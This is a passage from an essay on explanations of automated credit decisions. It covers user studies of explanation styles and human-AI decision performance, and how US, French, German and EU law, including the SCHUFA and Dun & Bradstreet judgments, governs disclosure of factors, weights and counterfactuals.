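When 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. Another 65 people saw all four styles side by side for the same person. They rated the explanation that described a similar customer lower than the one that listed changes that would reverse the decision, and sometimes lower than the other two styles as well.

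Interviews with 19 people suggest why. Several objected to judging one person by what somebody else had done, while some accepted a refusal more readily if it came with a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less. One participant who saw a list of factors thought that minus 7 for a man's existing debts was out of proportion, much as some SCHUFA customers objected to the weight of their address. The finding about similar customers may not apply to a comparison between Anna and Ben, because the lender approved Ben, while the customers in the study were all examples of failure.

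People who said they understood a decision process tended to call it fair, but the correlation was only 0.40. The explanations were all made up, so the fairness ratings can't show that an explanation is true.

Studies differ on whether counterfactuals or lists of factors help people more. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites several in which people found counterfactuals more useful for deciding what to do, especially after a refusal, but also evidence that a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person's needs may be worse than a list. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who assessed loan applications reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on factors. The reader's role may explain the difference, since an applicant wants to know what to change, while a loan officer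 wants to know whether the refusal is right.

People also seem to like explanations that include more than the minimum. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations, which describe a change that would not have altered the decision. Participants chose between a version with one factor and a version that added a second, supporting factor, and judged the longer one more useful 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for refused ones. The test measured preference rather than performance, and the apartment experiments show that more information can make people perform worse.

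Trust is also a weak guide. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. If a lender's model is faulty, an explanation could raise trust without helping anyone find the fault.

### Whether people decide better with help

The broadest evidence on joint decisions is about generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the apartment experiments, people with a model also did better on ordinary apartments than people without one, but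 worse than the model alone.

People using an AI showed larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because those studies may have differed in other ways, and they don't report a similar link for outperforming whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. They also left out simple predictive models, so the result is weak evidence about a scorecard with a list of weights.

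The benefit varies across individual experiments from large to none. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), manufacturing experts had a median error rate five times lower when the AI highlighted the relevant parts of an image than when it gave only its prediction. An expert can look at the highlighted spot to see whether something is wrong, but a loan officer who reads "debt: −40" can't check it against Anna's file in the same way.

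*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies and offers a more general reason. Explanations helped people detect fake hotel reviews but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people couldn't see for themselves. In a house-price experiment, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that SHAP values tended to pull people's estimates towards the AI's. A variant designed to show information that people's own judgments had missed did not have this effect.

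People may also need to find out when the system was wrong before they can learn when to rely on it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether Anna would have repaid.

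## What the law requires decision-makers to disclose

Laws on automated decisions differ in whether they require decision-makers to disclose the factors, their weights, or the effect of changing them. US credit law requires creditors to disclose the main factors. French law lets people ask public agencies for the weights as well. EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, and courts are still working out what that explanation must contain.

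### Factors: the reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on how lenders can comply.

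According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender discloses must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant.

It also describes how a lender can derive the reasons from a scoring system:

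1. Work out how many points the applicant got for each factor.
2. Choose a comparison group, either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval.
3. Calculate the group's average points for each factor.
4. Report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below these averages.

Suppose the invented lender uses the plain version of its model and has had only five applicants: the reference applicant, Anna, Ben, Dora and Emil. Ben scored exactly 0, so he is the only one at or slightly above the threshold.

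| Factor | Anna's points | Ben's points | Anna compared with Ben | Average of all five | Anna compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 160 | 160 | 0 | 168 | −8 |
| Debt | −110 | −100 | −10 | −122 | +12 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −60 | 0 | −36 | −24 |

If the lender compares Anna with Ben, debt is the only reason for her refusal. If it compares her with everyone, the reasons are her missed payment and then her income, and debt isn't listed because her debt share is below average. The commentary accepts both methods, so either notice would be lawful. A real lender would have far more applicants, but its two lists could still differ.

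The differences in the table are contributions whose baseline is the comparison group, so the regulation in effect lets the lender choose between two baselines. The barely approved group seems the better baseline for Anna, because comparing her with it shows how she differed from people who got the loan.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In the rule version, 60 of the points Anna lost come from her debt and her missed payment together, and the commentary doesn't explain how to divide them. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the first two. This similarity is hard to show for a model with many interactions, because the first two methods give no definite result to compare with.

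#### How little a notice can contain

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Anna's lender could therefore write only "debt payments" in her notice, without telling her the size of the effect, the threshold or what level of debt would have been acceptable.

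When a lender combines a score with a person's judgment, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey area and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

When an American lender has used a credit score from a bureau, another federal law requires it to also give the applicant a list of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept this list in place of the reasons for the refusal. For example, a short credit history may have lowered someone's score, while the lender refused the loan because of their income.

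A lender that uses a language model and copies the model's own explanation into the notice may not meet the requirement that reasons be accurate, because such explanations can leave out factors that influenced the decision.

All these provisions were still in the commentary in August 2026. The CFPB also issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about giving reasons for decisions made by complex algorithms. Circulars are only guidance, and the agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give applicants specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so lenders would have it even without the circulars.

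### Weights: decisions by French public agencies

France has one of the most explicit rules about weights. Under a law of 2016 and a decree of 2017, anyone who is the subject of an individual decision that a public agency based on an algorithm can ask for the following, in an intelligible form:

- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way
- the data it processed and where they came from
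- its parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, applied to the person's own situation
- the operations it carried out

The agency must provide this even if an official made the final decision. Because the agency must apply the weighting to the person's situation, a general table of coefficients would probably not be enough. If a French agency used the plain version, it could tell Anna that each missed payment deducts 60 points and that she lost 60 because she had missed one. But the decree doesn't mention a baseline, and an agency with a black-box model might argue that its parameters have no weighting in the ordinary sense.

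In June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, held that an agency must understand its algorithm well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it was applied to them. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

The right has exceptions for secrets protected by law and for information whose disclosure would hamper the prevention or investigation of offences. An agency that scores benefit recipients to choose whom to investigate could try to rely on the second exception, so the right may do little for the people who most want to use it.

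### When a score counts as a decision

The main EU rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people affected by such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These rules left a gap when one company calculated a score and another used it. A credit bureau could say it hadn't refused anyone, and a bank could say it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. The EU Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract.

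The person then has to show that the score played that role. In an Austrian case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court considered it sufficient that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or on account. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that any specific decision about the man had followed. It held that the right to an explanation concerns a score behind an actual decision.

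German courts have made it easier to prove that a company's decision depended heavily on a score. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, presumes this if the company pays for the bureau's service. The bureau can try to rebut the presumption. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted its own presumption, which requires evidence of an actual disadvantage.

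According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, the claimant must show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on this. SCHUFA could not defeat the presumption merely by pointing out that banks must by law assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

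This division of the burden seems fair. A refused customer knows when the bank refused them but can't see its procedures, while the bureau can ask the bank, its client, how it uses the score. Six German appeal courts had previously demanded more from claimants.

### Weights: the SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice developed this presumption in four judgments of 21 October 2026. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the court sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden for a new hearing. But the court's reasoning supports much of what the claimants wanted.

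In one of the cases, a man received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. It listed the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. For inquiries from a single bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why. He sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated his scores.

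The first court rejected this claim. The Dresden court then ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how meaningful the score was, though it did not have to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed.

The Federal Court of Justice set aside the order because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed him. They now have to establish whether companies relied heavily on his scores. If they did, Pfitzer writes, the 2023 letter was inadequate. A list of data types rated from "++" to "–" is not enough, and SCHUFA must explain:

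- the criteria by which it arrived at each rating
- how it weighed the data types against one another
- obvious puzzles, such as very different scores

*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the data types, which include general data (such as date of birth and gender), past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, use of credit, length of credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. Weights for these broad groups would be much less detailed than the twelve criteria of SCHUFA's new score, but they would still be useful to people whose rating fell when the new score replaced the old one.

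The court also found two parts of the Dresden order too vague to enforce. The first was the reference to criteria that influence the score "most strongly". This is reasonable, since the criteria with the largest coefficients, the largest contributions and the greatest importance can all be different. A claimant could be more precise by asking for the points gained or lost on each data type, compared with the average for all consumers. The second was the "meaningfulness" of the score. The court saw no right under the GDPR to know how scientifically sound a scoring model is, so a consumer may learn how heavily SCHUFA weighs something without learning whether that weight is justified.

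It is also unclear whether SCHUFA must explain the "base score" it calculates for consumers, which is the score they are most likely to look at. SCHUFA says it does not send this score to companies. If the Dresden court accepts this, the score can't have led to a refusal, so the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of it.

### Which factors may count in Germany

Some rules restrict which factors a decision can use. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) took effect on 20 November 2026. The law firm Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) reports that parliament added the section to the act that implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive.

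Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) creates an exception to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, but it doesn't by itself entitle a company to process personal data. The company also needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, explained this in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), six days after the section took effect.

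The section directly covers only scores that count as automated decisions. But the authorities want companies that rely on legitimate interests to take account of the section's lists of restrictions for every score, including one that only informs an employee. The restrictions may therefore still matter to a lender when a person makes the final decision.

The restrictions were controversial during drafting. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, objected to a February draft that banned address data, account data, age and sex from scores. It argued that fraudsters use certain addresses, such as large housing blocks, disproportionately often, and that excluding statistically relevant data can make scores less accurate. It wanted to keep the older German rule, which prohibited scores only if they were based on address data alone.

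The argument is more persuasive for fraud checks than for credit scores. A fraud check may need to take into account that ten people have used the same address this week. A credit score that marks down everyone in a district penalises reliable payers for their neighbours' records, and an address can also be a proxy for ethnicity. The older rule offered little protection against this, because a company could comply by using one other factor alongside the address.

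A 2024 draft of the section would also have required disclosure of how criteria were weighted. This would not have helped everyone with a score, because the section applies directly only where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply.

### Effects of change: the ten-euro phone contract

The leading judgment on the content of an explanation is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit bureau behind the assessment told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

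A court in Vienna asked an expert what the bureau should disclose. The expert's list would have given CK something close to a full scorecard. It included the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau would also have had to provide a list of other people's scores that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

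The Court of Justice, by contrast, confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated system worked and of the result. They need to understand the reasons for a decision to express their view and contest it properly. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the system, so a complex formula, such as an algorithm, isn't enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

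The court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations described earlier, though the court left the choice of form to the Vienna judges.

The lender could tell Anna that an income of €42,500 would have got her the loan. But that alone might not satisfy the rest of the judgment, which requires the explanation to let a person understand which of their data the system used. It would not tell her that her debt and her missed payment also counted. The court also did not specify which changes a company has to describe, so a company could choose the ones that suit it. A safer answer would list all three factors and give the effect of changing each.

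The judgment also requires explanations to be faithful, because a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". The bureau therefore had to explain to CK why the real assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her. An explanation based on a second model that uses different factors would be hard to defend under this standard, even if the two models' predictions nearly always matched.

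### Newer rights in the EU

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions and to scores that another party relies on heavily. Two newer EU laws also cover decisions in which the computer has a smaller role.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
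| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | Clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision; a chance to respond; a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

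The Consumer Credit Directive will probably matter most to applicants like Anna. She can ask the lender that refused her for an explanation without having to prove that nobody looked at her file or that one score was decisive. The lender has to explain its whole assessment, which may combine a bureau's score with the lender's own data. Countries had to adopt their national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian parliament. Germany's parliament passed its act only in April 2026.

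The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits, but its credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will add less to existing rights for loans than for decisions such as hiring, where an employer may use a ranking from an AI system but make the final choice itself.

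Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The effect on Article 86 is less clear because it is in a different chapter from those duties. A lender could argue that nobody can rely on a right concerning high-risk systems until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

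### Trade secrets, gaming and the chance to object

Companies usually argue that disclosing weights could let competitors copy the model and applicants manipulate it. German courts used to strongly protect companies' interest in keeping their models from competitors. In January 2014, under the data protection law of that time, the Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA did not have to disclose how it weighted the elements of its score. In October 2026, the same court ruled that SCHUFA could not withhold an explanation simply by asserting a trade secret.

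The fear that competitors will copy a model has some basis, because a few factor contributions can reveal a formula as simple as the plain version. A competitor would need many more explanations to reconstruct a model with hundreds of inputs, but it could collect them from customers.

The EU Court of Justice requires a company that considers some of the information secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

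This lets a judge check the company's account without the model being made public, but the process is slow. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the bureau had failed to give CK proper information. More than five years later, she was still in court over a contract worth €10 a month, and the Court of Justice sent the case back to Vienna.

The risk of manipulation justifies keeping some factors secret more than others. Publishing the weight of a missed payment doesn't help anyone to erase one, and applicants who pay on time because they know the weight are doing what the lender wants. But if a shop disclosed that deliveries to certain addresses raise its fraud score, fraudsters would use other addresses. A sensible rule would protect details that a dishonest person could easily exploit and require disclosure of the rest. A company that refuses to disclose any weights should have to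 show that all its factors could be easily exploited.

There is good evidence that people need explanations to discover errors. CK received a favourable assessment while a company was refusing her because of an unfavourable one. The man in the German case saw probabilities for the same bank that differed by a factor of ten. Both discrepancies might have had an innocent explanation, such as different scores for different products, but neither person could tell from what the bureaus had sent. For credit scores, this seems more serious than the risk that a competitor learns roughly how much weight a bureau gives to payment defaults. SCHUFA's decision to publish a full points table for its new score also weakens the claim that a bureau can't work without secrecy.

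### Whether technical explanations serve the law's purpose

If an explanation is meant to let someone contest a decision, the right format depends on what they want to contest. Suppose Emil finds that the lender recorded his debt share as 30% when it was really 20%. Under the rule version he scored −90, and correcting the error would raise his score to 20 and get him the loan, because his missed payment would no longer count. But debt contributed −80 by Shapley values, measured from the reference applicant, so he could easily conclude that the correction would only raise his score to −10, that he would still be refused, and that there was no point in complaining.

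The contribution of −80 is calculated correctly, but a lawyer who relied on it would give Emil bad advice. Emil needs to know the effect of changing his debt share to 20%. The Court of Justice was therefore right to mention the effects of different data, at least for people who dispute the facts.

Someone who objects to a factor, like the SCHUFA customer who asked why his flat mattered, needs evidence that the factor predicts defaults. Neither contributions nor counterfactuals contain this evidence, and the Federal Court of Justice has held that the GDPR doesn't entitle him to an explanation of the score's scientific basis. He would have to ask a regulator to examine the weight or argue that the law prohibits the factor.

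Discrimination is also hard to prove from one person's explanation. A woman who suspects that a lender treats women worse needs to compare her case with those of similar men, and the lender can't simply send her their files. An authority can obtain those files or run the model on altered copies of her application.

The law also requires an explanation to be short enough to understand and to describe the procedure the company actually used. A twelve-line scorecard can meet both conditions. A short explanation of a black-box model with thousands of settings always leaves something out, and the company has to show that the omission doesn't mislead. European law does not prohibit such models for this reason, but it makes the company responsible for a difficulty it could have avoided by choosing a readable model.

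Courts can reduce the difficulty by ordering a test instead of deciding which attribution method is correct. If Emil sued, a judge could have the lender rerun his application with a debt share of 20% and everything else unchanged. That single run would show whether the error was the reason he was denied the loan.
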